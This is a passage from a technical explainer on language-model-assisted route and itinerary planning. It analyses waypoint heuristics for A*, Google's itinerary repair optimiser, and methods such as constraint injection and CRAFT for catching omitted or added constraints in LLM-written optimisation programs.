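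If a waypoint lies in an enclosed yard, the strict variant finds no route, even when the way from start to goal is clear. The original version can still finish without reaching that waypoint. Deleting waypoints inside obstacles doesn't prevent this failure, because the yard is open ground.

A reachable waypoint can force a detour. On an open grid where the robot moves only up, down, left or right, the shortest path from (0,0) to (10,0) takes 10 steps. Going through a waypoint at (5,4) takes 18 steps, 9 to the waypoint and 9 more to the goal. The waypoint passes every check because it is on the map and not inside an obstacle. The order of the waypoints matters too. Both (7,0) and (3,0) lie on the shortest path, but a robot that has to visit them in that order also takes 18 steps (7 + 4 + 7). In general, the strict variant finds a shortest path only if some shortest path passes through all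 the waypoints in the given order.

When (5,4) is only a hint, the search still returns the 10-step path. It starts along the bottom row, spreads upwards until it reaches the waypoint, and then finishes along the bottom row. It expands at least 16 cells, compared with 11 for plain A*. Alabbasi and colleagues observed much the same on their networks, where poor waypoints mainly made the search longer and had little effect on the path.

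Xiao and Yamasaki ran the strict variant with GPT-5.5 on the maps they used for LLM-Advisor, searching at full resolution. It returned a valid route on 98% of the Easy maps and 100% of the Hard ones. But only 24% of the routes on the Easy maps and 36% on the Hard ones were at least as good as the baseline route from the coarse lattice.

This result is remarkable because full-resolution A* without waypoints can choose any route on the lattice and many others, so it can never do worse than that baseline. In the strict variant, each piece of the route is optimal between its two ends, so the entire loss comes from the choice of waypoints. The waypoints also cause the 2% of invalid routes, since A* without waypoints found a route on every map.

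Although GPT-5.5 is a far better language model than GPT-3.5, its waypoints still did more harm than good on most maps. Where some ground is harder to cross, even a waypoint a few cells off the dry track sends the robot into the mud and back out. Falling back to the baseline route whenever the waypoints made the route worse would have removed the harm and kept the improvements on 24% and 36% of the maps, but deleting the waypoints would have worked even better.

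### What the successors repair

Zeng and colleagues tried LLM-A* on larger maps and found it hardly faster than A*. On a map of 250 by 250 cells, its search took 229 seconds, compared with 245 for A*. Much of the slowness came from the code, which looked through a long list to check whether it had already visited a cell and recalculated the priority of every waiting cell each time the search switched targets. Their version, iLLM-A*, uses a hash table for the lookup, delays most of the recalculation, and tests for collisions with simple bounding boxes first. It also gives the language model examples of waypoints that worked well on other maps, and if the model returns more than two waypoints, it keeps only the two nearest the start.

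iLLM-A* needs 0.21 seconds for the 250-cell map, which is where the "1000×" in the title comes from. But A* with the same programming improvements and no language model needs 0.66 seconds. Better code thus accounts for a factor of about 350, and the waypoints for a factor of three. On maps of 450 by 450 cells the waypoints' share grows to a factor of 11, with paths 8% longer than the shortest. On the smaller maps, Zeng and colleagues report an average excess of 4.4% for iLLM-A* and 7.9% for LLM-A*.

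Ha, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *MMP-A**, deal with the waypoints themselves. They built 200 maps full of corridors and dead ends, the very places where an overview should help most. LLM-A* did worse than plain A* there, with 112% to 192% of its operations depending on the language model. Their system, MMP-A*, shows the map and the numbered waypoints to a vision-language model, which picks the ones worth keeping. It also multiplies the added term by 0.7 each time the search moves on to the next waypoint, so that later waypoints have less influence. The results for GPT-4o-mini's waypoints, with Qwen2.5-VL as the vision-language model, separate the two repairs:

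| Treatment of the waypoints | Operations (A* = 100%) | Path length (shortest = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLM-A*) | 115% | 103.5% |
| Fading influence only | 136% | 100.9% |
| Visual selection only | 74% | 103.7% |
| Both (MMP-A*) | 81% | 102.3% |

Visual selection reduces the number of operations, and the fading influence shortens the paths but adds some operations back. With three of the four language models, MMP-A* needed 81% to 97% of A*'s operations. With the fourth, the small Qwen2.5-7B, it needed 150% to 181%, because the vision-language model can only remove waypoints and can't supply better ones when all the suggestions lead into dead ends.

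Ha and colleagues also prove that the estimate can exceed the true remaining distance by at most 0.7^k times the longest distance on the map, where k is the number of switches so far. This limit is loose. If the longest distance is 150 steps, the estimate may still be 51 steps too high after three switches. The limit also doesn't by itself bound the length of the path, because MMP-A* keeps the shortcut of never returning to a finished cell.

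Both successors improve LLM-A* largely by using fewer waypoints, which makes it hard to tell how much the language model contributes. If the goal becomes the target after the last waypoint, as in the original pseudocode, a search with two waypoints near the start runs as weighted A* most of the time. With an empty list, which MMP-A* allows, it runs as weighted A* throughout. Neither paper compares its method with weighted A*, so some or even most of the remaining gain could come from the exaggerated estimate.

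### Is the search still faster once the language model has answered?

Operation counts leave out the language model's own work. So, evidently, do the search times of Zeng and colleagues, who report 0.001 seconds for the smallest map although their language model has 32 billion parameters. Their figures do show how quickly it would have to answer:

| Map | A*, improved code | iLLM-A* | Time saved |
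|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 0.002 s | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |
| 250 × 250 | 0.66 s | 0.21 s | 0.45 s |
| 300 × 300 | 1.62 s | 0.33 s | 1.29 s |
| 450 × 450 | 9.05 s | 0.79 s | 8.26 s |

In Xiao and Yamasaki's tests, GPT-5.5 took a median of 9.0 seconds to suggest waypoints for an Easy map and 10.4 seconds for a Hard one. Both are longer than the largest time saving in the table. A smaller language model could answer within eight seconds, which would save some time overall on the largest maps but hardly any on the others. Even that gain depends on the classical code being slow. Zeng and colleagues wrote theirs in Python, and a faster implementation of A* would shrink the saving without speeding up the language model.

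Ha and colleagues do include the AI models' response time. MMP-A* is slower than A* on small, simple maps, and matches or beats it only on the largest and most complex ones, up to 240 by 400 cells. How much this result means depends on which implementation of A* is used for comparison. On a map of about that size, Zeng and colleagues stopped the original A* code after ten minutes, while their improved version finished in 1.62 seconds. Two calls to AI models would add little to a ten-minute search but a lot to one that takes 1.62 seconds.

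The network experiment saves the least relative to the effort it takes. GPT-4.1 reads a list of all the connections among 1,000 nodes so that A* can expand 37 fewer nodes. Alabbasi and colleagues leave the timing to future work. They suggest that the waypoints could be prepared in advance, but anyone who knows the start and destination in advance can compute and store the shortest path itself.

Waypoints are more useful when they are part of the request. If the driver has to cross the new bridge because the old one cannot bear the van's weight, the 12-minute path is the right answer, and a search that treats the bridge as a hint may return the wrong one. The strict variant is then the better choice, and it correctly fails when the bridge is unreachable. LLM-A* silently deletes waypoints inside obstacles, but the program should not do this to a waypoint the driver requires, because it could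 then return a route that violates the request.

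## How does an optimiser repair an infeasible itinerary, and what can the repair lose?

Holiday plans also mix stops that matter to the traveller with stops that are only suggestions. A traveller may insist on one museum but not care which park comes after it. A program that rearranges the trip to fit the opening hours can easily drop the museum and keep the park. The trip planner that Zhai and Awasthi described in June 2025 has to choose which stops to keep for "AI trip ideas", a Google Search feature that suggests day-by-day itineraries.

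### How Google's system repairs a draft

Once the system has Gemini's draft, the opening hours and travel times, and some substitute activities, the optimiser works in two stages.

In the first stage, the optimiser plans single days. It finds the best timetable for every set of activities up to a certain size, then scores the set mainly on how closely the day resembles the draft and whether the timetable respects opening hours and travel times. A completely infeasible day scores zero. The search is exhaustive, but dynamic programming keeps it fast by solving small cases first and reusing the answers in larger ones.

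Zhai and Awasthi don't publish their formula. A standard one for such problems uses E(S, j), the earliest possible arrival at activity j after all the other activities in the set S:

E(S, j) = the smallest value of E(S without j, i) + visit time at i + travel time from i to j, over all i in S other than j.

If the traveller would reach j before it opens, they wait, and if they would arrive too late, the program discards the entry. In the three-stop example, the van can finish B and C by minute 25 if C comes last, or by minute 30 if B comes last. It can then reach A from C at minute 25 + 20 = 45, or from B at minute 30 + 10 = 40. The program keeps the earlier time, 40, which belongs to the order C-B-A and gets the van home at minute 50. For ten activities, a table of 5,120 entries replaces a list of 3.6 million orders.

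The second stage divides the activities among the days to maximise the sum of the daily scores, without repeating any activity. This is weighted set packing, which is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form, and Google uses local search instead of an exact method. The optimiser starts from the draft, swaps activities between two days whenever this raises the total, and stops when no swap helps. In the post's example, the draft schedules a science museum visit after closing time. The optimiser moves the visit to an earlier slot on day 1, which makes room to move a hike from day 3 to day 2, where it is closer to the other activities.

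Two real requests show what Gemini and the optimiser each contribute. One user wanted a weekend in New York with "lots of lesser known museums" and no large crowds. The full system suggested places such as the New York Transit Museum. Without Gemini's draft, the itinerary also included the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Guggenheim. For San Francisco, Gemini chose suitable art museums and viewpoints but scheduled a long journey across the city one day, so the optimiser regrouped the activities to avoid it.

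These are chosen examples. The post publishes no failure rates, either for Gemini's drafts or for the repaired itineraries.

### Where local search gets stuck

Suppose an optimiser for the delivery van can only swap neighbouring stops. It starts with A-B-C, which reaches C at minute 30, five minutes late. Swapping A and B gives B-A-C, which reaches C at minute 45, and swapping B and C gives A-C-B, which still reaches C at minute 30. Neither swap reduces the lateness, so the search stops at an infeasible route, although C-B-A is on time.

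This search would succeed if it also accepted exchanges that left the lateness unchanged, because it could then continue from A-C-B to C-A-B, which is on time, and then to C-B-A. It would also succeed if it could exchange any two stops, since it would find C-B-A in one step. Google's exhaustive search within a day avoids this problem, but its exchanges between days can stall in the same way.

For example, the draft of a two-day trip might put two museums on Monday, when both are closed, and a park and a market on Tuesday. Both days are full, so an activity can change days only by swapping with another. In this example, a feasible day scores 10, minus 1 for each activity moved from the other day.

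| Itinerary | Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | both museums: 0 | park and market: 10 | 10 |
| After exchanging one museum and the park | museum and park: 0 | museum and market: 9 | 9 |
| After exchanging both pairs | park and market: 8 | both museums: 8 | 16 |

Any single exchange leaves one closed museum on Monday and makes Tuesday worse. The search therefore keeps the draft, which includes two closed museums, although a feasible plan with a much higher score exists.

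According to the published description, Google's optimiser could return an infeasible day, because such a day scores zero but is not forbidden. This is an inference, not a reported failure, and Google may exchange several activities at once or run a final check that the post leaves out. However, the phrase "completely infeasible" suggests that a day with a smaller violation could score more than zero, which would make the optimiser more likely to keep it. To guarantee a feasible itinerary, the optimiser must reject every infeasible day, even if it then has to leave part of the day empty.

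For short trips, Google could avoid the stall by trying every possible division of activities among days. There are only 34,650 ways to divide twelve activities among three days with four on each. Adding twelve possible substitutes raises the number to about 94 billion, which makes local search much more attractive.

*ROAM* (Ye and Lin, 2026) gives exact repair rules for a planner covering four Chinese cities. The program first orders each day's stops to keep distances short, with a preference for highly rated places, and then simulates the day. If the traveller would reach a stop after closing time, the program tries swapping it with each later stop and keeps a swap that reduces the number of violations. After at most ten rounds, it drops any stops it could not repair. Without this repair, about 30% of visits began after closing time.

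The rule moves a late stop to a later position, which cannot make it punctual unless a detour is quicker than the direct way. Only a stop that moves earlier can benefit. In the three-stop example, the late stop, C, is already last, so the program has no later position to try and drops it. The customer with the deadline gets no delivery, although the van could have served all three.

The formal problem in ROAM also enforces opening hours only partly, because its feasibility condition only requires arrival before closing time. This allows a traveller to arrive at 16:59 for a two-hour visit to a museum that closes at 17:00, or at 08:30 at a museum that opens at 10:00.

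### How much of the original plan survives?

Google's optimiser has to weigh similarity to the draft against travel time. Its actual weights are not public, but in a simple version, each activity kept from the draft is worth w minutes of travel. Suppose a small museum across town adds 50 minutes compared with a famous one near the hotel. The optimiser would keep the small museum at w = 60 but replace it with the famous one at w = 40. For the New York request, a low w could therefore put the Guggenheim back into the plan. A very high w, however, would preserve the long journey across San Francisco.

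Similarity to the original itinerary is also only a proxy for what the user wanted. Replacing the Transit Museum with either another little-known museum or the Metropolitan changes one activity, but only the Metropolitan contradicts the request. Gemini's importance levels can help keep the Transit Museum in the itinerary, but they don't help to choose its replacement. The optimiser would need to compare possible replacements with the request to do that.

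*LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this. A language model gives every candidate place a preference score, for example 5 for a museum and 1 for a market if the user cares most about culture. A solver then finds the best route within the time limit. The user can explain what is wrong with the route and have the solver try again, so a bad score can be corrected.

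Even with good scores, an optimiser can shorten a route by leaving out errands. *LLMAP*, by Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025), plans errands, such as visits to a pharmacy and a bank, on the way to a destination. Its language model uses the user's request to set the weights on place quality and distance. An ordinary shortest-path search tends to go straight to the destination. Without the system's own search algorithm, the routes completed 17% of the errands, compared with 92% for the full system with GPT-3.5. That algorithm first maximises the number of completed errands and only then trades quality against distance, so it does not skip an errand to shorten the route.

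The evidence on how much a repair changes is better for plans the traveller has already accepted. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable and compared three ways of revising the itinerary. The first sends the updated problem to Z3, an SMT solver, and plans the trip afresh. The second uses IPyHOPPER, a classical repair program without a language model, which replaces a small part of the plan and tries a larger part if that fails. In the third, a language model edits the itinerary directly. The table gives the results, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model in the methods that use one.

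| Method | Success, one disruption | Plan kept | Success, several disruptions | Plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan from Z3 | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Repair by IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Edits by the language model | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

(Success with one disruption includes recognising the 125 of 500 cases that had no solution. The shares of the plan kept cover successful repairs only.)

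After a single disruption, Z3 changed an average of 6.6 parts of the plan, such as a flight or a hotel, while IPyHOPPER changed one. Z3 made more changes because its formal problem didn't include a preference for keeping the hotel that the traveller had already booked. The difference was just as large in the 346 cases that both methods repaired, so it doesn't come from one method succeeding on easier trips.

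The paper also defines an ideal repair as the feasible itinerary with the fewest changes. Under this definition, feasibility is a constraint and similarity to the original itinerary is the objective, so an optimiser can never keep a visit to a closed museum to make the itineraries more similar. None of the three methods guarantees an ideal repair. IPyHOPPER came close to one change per disruption, but 12 of its 200 runs with several disruptions hit the five-minute time limit.

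Direct editing with Gemini repaired 46 of 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that had also lost an attraction. IPyHOPPER repaired 47 and 41, respectively. The two groups contained different itineraries, so the second may have been harder for other reasons. Still, an editor that can make only a few local changes would probably fail more often when several bookings depend on each other.

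A repair can do more harm if the planner doesn't tell the traveller about it. When a request includes more attractions than the time allows, ROAM drops some, and Ye and Lin acknowledge that the written itinerary "does not always surface" this. A planner could at least list what it removed and why, or ask the traveller to change the request instead of changing the route.

Some feasible plans are exhausting. ROAM's three-day itineraries for Shanghai in sunny weather contain 33 stops, or 11 a day. If visits average an hour, the system's default, a twelve-hour day leaves one hour for all travel and meals. Ye and Lin count more stops as better, and their test of 36 requests involved no travellers. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated traveller to estimate fatigue and found that 18 language models also tended to produce itineraries that were technically feasible but exhausting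 and far from the traveller's stated preferences.

### What if there is no draft to repair?

An older system, *TRIP-PAL* (2024), avoids repair because it takes only information, not an itinerary, from the language model. GPT-4, now long out of date, supplied a city's sights, with a visiting time and a popularity score from 1 to 10 for each. Fast Downward, a general-purpose automated planner, then used A* with an admissible heuristic to find the one-day plan with the highest total score. Unlike local search, this method cannot get stuck in a local optimum, and the plan it finds is optimal for the formal problem.

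For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4 the sights, their scores, the visiting times and the travel times, and asked it to write the day plan itself. The plan had to fit all visits and travel between the start and end hours and make the total score as high as possible. GPT-4 kept to the time limit better when the prompt asked for times such as 14:00 than when it used AM and PM. An automated planner treats the limit as a constraint, so the wording of a prompt cannot affect whether its plan keeps to the limit.

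One weakness of *TRIP-PAL* is that it measures a user's preferences by what tourists in general like. Given the New York request for little-known museums without crowds, its objective would favour the Metropolitan, so a plan could be proved optimal and still not be what the user asked for. Google's use of a draft preserves more of the request, but without a proof of optimality.

### Do Google's road trips work the same way?

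*New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026) announced in November 2026 that Ask Maps, the part of Google Maps that answers questions in ordinary language, could now plan road trips. Users get a day-by-day schedule, can see live traffic and whether the next stop is open, and can ask for changes on the way, according to Newsroom America's summary, *Google Maps Adds AI Trip Itineraries and Appointment Booking for the Holidays* (2026). Neither that summary nor Google's August article on trips in the Gemini app, *How Gemini plans such detailed vacation itineraries for you* (Armstrong, 2026), mentions an optimiser, checker or error rate, although the August article promises a plan that "accounts for all your constraints". They also don't establish whether the 2025 optimiser is still in use.

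In an early test, described in *Google Maps has an AI road trip planner*, Singh (2026) used Ask Maps to plan a three-day trip from Lucknow to Varanasi in northern India, with two cities on the way, vegetarian restaurants and about four hours' driving a day. Within seconds, Ask Maps produced an itinerary that met the restaurant and driving conditions. But each city is less than 200 kilometres by road from the next, so almost any sensible itinerary would have met the driving limit. A harder test would include a museum that closes on the only day the traveller is in town, and would record whether Ask Maps moved the visit, dropped it or scheduled it anyway.

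## How can a solver return a correct answer to the wrong problem?

In the planners described so far, the language model first proposes a route, a few waypoints or a draft itinerary. It can instead write only the formal problem, usually as a short program, and leave the route to the solver. For example, a dispatcher types "one van, three stops, at C by minute 25", the language model turns this into a program, and the solver runs it. The dispatcher can rely on the resulting route only if the program includes everything in the request.

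### Omitted and added constraints

An omitted constraint is a requirement of the user that is missing from the formal problem, and an added constraint is a restriction that the user never asked for. The three-stop example shows how differently such mistakes can turn out:

| Program | Routes it allows | Minimum | Route it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | the three that reach C by minute 25 | 50 | D-C-B-A-D |
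| Deadline omitted | all six | 50 | D-C-B-A-D or D-A-B-C-D |
| Added rule: A comes last | D-C-B-A-D and D-B-C-A-D | 50 | D-C-B-A-D |
| Added rule: B comes last | D-C-A-B-D | 65 | D-C-A-B-D |

Only the last mistake changes the minimum, so comparing the result with the known answer of 50 would not reveal the omitted deadline or the rule that A comes last.

Trying other deadlines would hardly help. D-C-B-A-D reaches C at minute 20, so for every deadline from minute 20 onwards the minimum is 50 minutes, with or without the constraint. Different driving times can expose the mistake. If a one-way street makes the drive from D to A take 9 minutes while the drive back still takes 10, D-A-B-C-D takes 49 minutes. The program without the deadline then gives 49 and the correct one gives 50. *FLARE* (2026) warns about this dependence on the data. People write formulations to reuse them, and a formulation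 that passes a check on one set of numbers can fail on the next. *ModelEquivBench* (2026) also points out that equal optimal values don't guarantee the same optimal solutions. With the original driving times, the correct program has one optimal route and the program without the deadline has two.

Real requests produce both kinds of mistake. In LLMAP, the errand planner of Yuan and colleagues, the language model extracts the kinds of place to visit, any required order and any time limit from the request. Given "I want to go to the supermarket and the library today", a language model sometimes concluded that the supermarket had to come first because the sentence mentions it first. When the researchers supplied the correct constraints, LLMAP's search never exceeded a time limit. When OpenAI's o1 extracted the constraints, it got 90% of the time limits right, and its extraction errors caused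 the same search to produce routes that overran by an average of 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes.

People also leave out constraints. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues gave an SMT solver the time limit, the required order and the opening hours, but no requirement to run the errands. Its routes mostly went straight to the destination and completed 14% of the errands.

### From the request to the mathematics to the code

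Many systems have the language model write a mathematical formulation first and then the code, and a constraint can be lost at either step. *OptArgus* (2026) describes losses at the second step, where the formulation includes, say, a capacity limit for every vehicle, but the code never adds it. Someone who reviews only the formulas will miss this error.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, measured how often the mathematics and the code disagree. They had six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model now about two years old, write both versions for 3,034 optimisation problems. An SMT solver searched for a decision that one version allows and the other forbids. If the van's program lacked the deadline in its formulas, for example, the solver could return D-A-B-C-D. If no such decision exists, the two versions allow the same decisions, and a further query tests whether they rank them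 the same way. Of the 9,772 pairs that this method could settle, 1,905 (19%) differed. The researchers had complete results for individual constraints in 951 pairs. The code lacked a constraint from the mathematics in 415 of these and had one that the mathematics lacked in 546.

The mathematics and the code can agree and both be wrong. Zhang and colleagues repaired the outputs, mostly by generating the code directly from the mathematics, until the two matched in 16,053 of 18,204. Only 7,308 of the matching outputs (46%) had the right optimal value. The rest consistently described the wrong problem, apart from any cases where the benchmark's own answer was wrong. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) attributes 37.3% of the errors on one general optimisation benchmark and 20.0% on another to missing constraints, which gives some idea of how much of this is omission.

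Opt-Verifier itself uses a language model to judge the formulation. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it flagged 87% of the pairs that differed, but also 58% of the equivalent pairs. That many false alarms would lead engineers or language models to try to fix a lot of correct code.

### Constraint injection

Luo and colleagues test the constraints themselves. Their method, constraint injection, needs a problem for which a correct reference program already exists.

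1. Find a feasible route and alter it to make several infeasible ones, each of which breaks exactly one kind of constraint.
2. Take the program that the language model wrote and replace its objective with a constant, so that the solver no longer cares how good a route is.
3. Add constraints that fix one of the prepared routes, and ask the solver whether any solution remains.
4. Repeat this for each prepared route. The program passes if it accepts the feasible route and rejects all the others.

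For the van, the prepared routes could look like this:

| Injected route | What it breaks | Correct program | Deadline omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-C-B-A-D | nothing | accepts | accepts |
| D-A-B-C-D | the deadline at C | rejects | **accepts** |
| D-C-A-D | B gets no visit | rejects | rejects |
| D-C-D and a separate loop A-B-A | the loop never touches the depot | rejects | rejects |

The second row reveals the missing deadline, whichever of the two 50-minute routes the solver would have returned. Each bad route breaks only one constraint so that a second violation can't hide an omission. For example, D-A-C-D is late at C but also skips B, so the program without the deadline would still reject it, and the missing deadline would go unnoticed.

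When a limit has a lot of slack, a small change to the route may not exceed it, so Luo and colleagues tighten the limit as well as changing the route. In one of their examples, two vans carry loads of 14.5 and 16.1, and moving one customer changes the loads to 18.0 and 12.6. With the capacity set to 17.48, the original plan still fits but the altered one doesn't, so a program that accepts both doesn't enforce the capacity limit properly.

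The researchers used this test to filter training data written by two strong language models of early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Of 7,347 programs that returned the right optimal value, 550 (7.5%) failed the injection test because their constraints were wrong. Of these, 450 left out required constraints and 100 added extra ones. Most of the omissions (268) allowed unvisited customers or closed loops, and 56 concerned time windows.

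### The scores on VRPBench

VRPCoder is a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, that writes vehicle-routing programs. It was trained on the filtered programs, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for programs that ran, had the right optimal value and passed injection. Luo and colleagues compare it with other language models on VRPBench, which has 700 problems covering 21 variants of vehicle routing, with features such as several depots, time windows or paired pickups and deliveries.

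| Language model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.0% |
| VRPCoder | 93.0% |
| VRPCoder, trained without injection | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, from which VRPCoder started | 0.6% |

Injection added four percentage points, or 28 problems, which is a useful gain for a small language model. Nineteen of the 28 are among the 250 problems that the researchers took from other benchmarks, which differ most from the training data. Both large general models in the table have since had successors, so the table is weak evidence of the current gap between small and large models.

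On VRPBench, "solved" means only that a program's optimal value matches the reference, a test that Luo and colleagues show to be inadequate. They leave a constraint-by-constraint evaluation of the final programs to future work. If Gemini's successful programs failed injection as often as the training programs did, about 88% of its programs would both match the reference value and pass injection. This estimate is rough because the two sets of problems differ. The comparison between the two versions of VRPCoder also relies on matching optimal values, so injection may have improved the constraints by more than the four-point difference suggests.

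The van's problem is one of the types that VRPCoder solves less reliably. It solved 74% of 50 problems with a single vehicle and time windows, a variant absent from its training.

### What the injected routes miss

Injection can miss errors that arise only when constraints interact. Suppose B doesn't open until minute 20 and a van that arrives early has to wait. On D-B-C-A-D, the van reaches B at minute 15, waits five minutes and gets to C at minute 30. A program that permits the waiting but leaves it out of later arrival times would calculate that the van reaches C at minute 25, and would wrongly accept the route. It would still pass all four tests in the table. In particular, it would reject D-A-B-C-D, because the van is late on that route even though it never waits.

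Added constraints can also go undetected, because injecting one feasible route tests only whether the program allows that route. The rule that A comes last permits D-C-B-A-D, so the table above would not reveal it, but injecting D-C-A-B-D as a second feasible route would. Luo and colleagues add that injection doesn't directly test every rule about leaving and returning to the depot. Penalties for lateness, as opposed to hard deadlines, are checked by comparing optimal values instead.

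The larger difficulty is that a new request comes without a reference program, so injection is mainly a tool for training and benchmarking. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) proposes tests that need no reference answer. Each test changes a number in the problem and checks whether the solution responds as it would in any correct formulation. For instance, more capacity can't make the best plan worse, and an earlier deadline can't make the best route shorter. The tests raised no false alarms on correct formulations. They caught 56.1% of the planted errors of the main kinds, and 40.4% of the errors that left the optimal value unchanged.

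In the three-stop example, a deadline of minute 19 would expose a program that omits the deadline. The correct program then has no solution, while the program without the deadline still returns a 50-minute route. The test requires someone to know that no solution should exist. Li and Hai's system runs this kind of test only when it has a trusted formulation to confirm this. A delivery firm could write such a test by hand by setting the deadline at C to minute 0, when no van can be there.

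Li and Hai also prove that their method can't detect certain errors. It misses an added constraint that doesn't affect the solution at any of the values tried. Most of the tests also miss a consistent unit error, such as a deadline in minutes that the program treats as hours, because the solution still changes in the right direction.

### CRAFT: four functions for a fixed search

A language model that writes a whole program has many opportunities to make mistakes. *CRAFT* (Elmahallawy and Eldawy, 2026) reduces these opportunities by using the same search program for every request, an extended version of Dijkstra's algorithm that runs on real road maps. In its running example, a driver whose electric car has 10% charge left wants to stop at a park with a playground and then at a Thai restaurant. The language model first turns the request into a structured list of stops, limits and preferences.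 Ordinary code then converts the units and finds the start and destination on the map. Finally, the language model writes four short functions that encode the request's requirements for the search.

The search runs over states. Each state is a triple s = (v, **R**, f), where v is the current road junction, **R** lists the quantities the request requires tracking, such as remaining charge and stops visited, and f is the cost so far. Two arrivals at the same junction with different charge are different states, because one car may be able to continue where the other can't.

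A path is feasible if it meets three conditions. It leads from the requested start to the requested destination. Every step constraint holds at every junction along the way, for example that the battery isn't empty. And every trip constraint holds at the destination, for example that the driver has visited all the stops. For the delivery van, the four functions would do the following:

| Function | Its job | For the van |
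|---|---|---|
| Start | creates the first state | at D, minute 0, no stops visited |
| Expand | follows one road and updates the state, or blocks the move if it breaks a step constraint | adds the driving time, marks the stop as visited, and blocks a first arrival at C after minute 25 |
| IsGoal | recognises a finished route | at D, with all three stops visited |
| Dominates | decides whether one state at a place makes another redundant | the same stops visited, at an earlier time |

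If Expand lacks the line about minute 25, the search doesn't enforce the deadline, just as in the earlier program. A mistake in Dominates can prevent the search from finding any route, even if Expand and IsGoal describe the request correctly. This would happen if Dominates compared only the times and ignored which stops the van has visited. The van can always reach a stop sooner by driving there directly from the depot than by visiting another stop first, so the search would discard every state with two visited stops.

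This makes CRAFT's guarantee weaker than that of an SMT solver. A language model that writes formulas for an SMT solver can misstate the problem, but it can't affect how the solver searches. In CRAFT the model also writes part of the search, so the program may miss the best route even for the problem as written. Elmahallawy and Eldawy compared CRAFT's correct routes with the optimum. When GPT-4.1 wrote the functions, the average gap was at most 1.4% for each type of request. With the small open language model gpt-oss-20b, it reached 15% on requests to visit as many places as possible in a limited time.

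### How often CRAFT gets the request wrong

The benchmark has 2,600 requests on Californian roads. The main part consists of 1,000 requests about charging, ordered and unordered stops, and visiting as many places as possible. Another 600 cover highways, stops described in free text, and long trips, and the remaining 1,000 follow the pattern of LLMAP's requests. A hand-written checker replays each route on the map and tests every constraint. These are the numbers of correct answers on the main part:

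| Language model | CRAFT | LLMAP | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 934 | 421 | 265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 911 | 420 | 200 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 824 | 408 | 200 |

(Fifty of the requests have no solution, and reporting this counts as correct.)

CRAFT's failures are of very different kinds, and some are much easier to notice than others:

| CRAFT with | Code error or timeout | No route reported, although one exists | Route violates the request |
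|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 26 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38 | 20 | 31 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 118 | 34 | 24 |

The last column counts violations, which are properly computed routes that break the request. They are more worrying than crashes because the driver can't tell that anything went wrong. With GPT-4.1, 15 of the 901 routes that CRAFT returned were violations, or one in sixty. The weakest of the three language models crashed far more often than Flash Lite but produced slightly fewer violations. Counting only successful runs would not separate these two kinds of failure.

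The good results also depend on familiar kinds of request. All 2,600 requests follow nine patterns, and the checker has each pattern's requirements built in. GPT-4.1 extracted every field correctly on them 93.5% of the time and Flash Lite 95.5%. Someone who deploys CRAFT could use the extracted fields to check each finished route automatically. That would catch a missing line in Expand, but not a requirement that the language model misread at the start, because the check would contain the same mistake.

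Long trips fail mainly because the search runs out of time. On the statewide map, which has 1.2 million junctions, CRAFT succeeded on 94.5% of 200 electric-car trips with Flash Lite, but only 75.0% with GPT-4.1 and 71.6% with gpt-oss-20b. Elmahallawy and Eldawy then changed the search order to favour states close to the destination, as A* does, without changing the generated functions. Success rose to 96.0%, 92.5% and 87.3%. All 69 additional successes had previously hit the 15-minute time limit, so the original functions were good enough for those trips.

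### When the solver cannot express a requirement

LLMAP's scores in the comparison hardly change from one language model to the next. Its search program tries the possible orders of the stops, discards those that violate the required sequence, uses Dijkstra's algorithm to choose specific places for each remaining order, and then checks the time limit and opening hours. If the full list of errands doesn't fit, it tries shorter lists. The program doesn't model a battery, and on the 200 electric-car requests in the main set, LLMAP was right on exactly the 92 that need no charging stop.

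Improving the language model cannot fix this kind of omitted constraint, because even a model that understood the request perfectly would have nowhere to enter the remaining charge or a limit on the distance between two stops. About 400 of LLMAP's 1,000 answers violated the request. LLMAP did much better on requests modelled on its own dataset, with 754 to 775 correct answers out of 1,000, compared with 761 to 924 for CRAFT.

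A designer therefore has to choose between a fixed form and generated functions. A fixed form rules out mistakes in the code but silently drops any requirement that has no field. Generated functions can express almost anything, but each one can contain a bug. A form could at least have a field for "requirements I could not enter", so that the user learns what was left out before setting off.

### Requests that are hard to turn into constraints

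Some parts of a request have no exact meaning until somebody chooses one. If a CRAFT user gives a time budget but doesn't say how long each stop takes, the system assumes 30 minutes. One request in the benchmark allows two hours to visit as many places as possible out of two pharmacies, a library and a bank. Four 30-minute stops would leave no time for travel, so the assumption rules out visiting all four. A driver who only needs to drop off a library book and withdraw cash might well manage it. The default adds a constraint that the user didn't state, and a benchmark based on the same assumption won't count this as an error.

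A route can pass a test for "avoiding highways" and still use them for much of its length. Some trips in the data are impossible without highways, so Elmahallawy and Eldawy count a route as correct if it uses less highway than the fastest route through the same stops. CRAFT passed this test on 155 to 192 of 200 requests, depending on the language model. About 40% of the routes used no highway, but one ran on highways for 52% of its length, which a driver who asked to avoid them might not accept.

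Free-text descriptions are harder still, because the map data can identify a Thai restaurant but have no column for "a park with a playground". CRAFT compares the phrase with a text description of each candidate place. It first uses a numerical similarity score to remove places that clearly don't match, then uses a language model to classify each remaining place as a match or not, based on its description.

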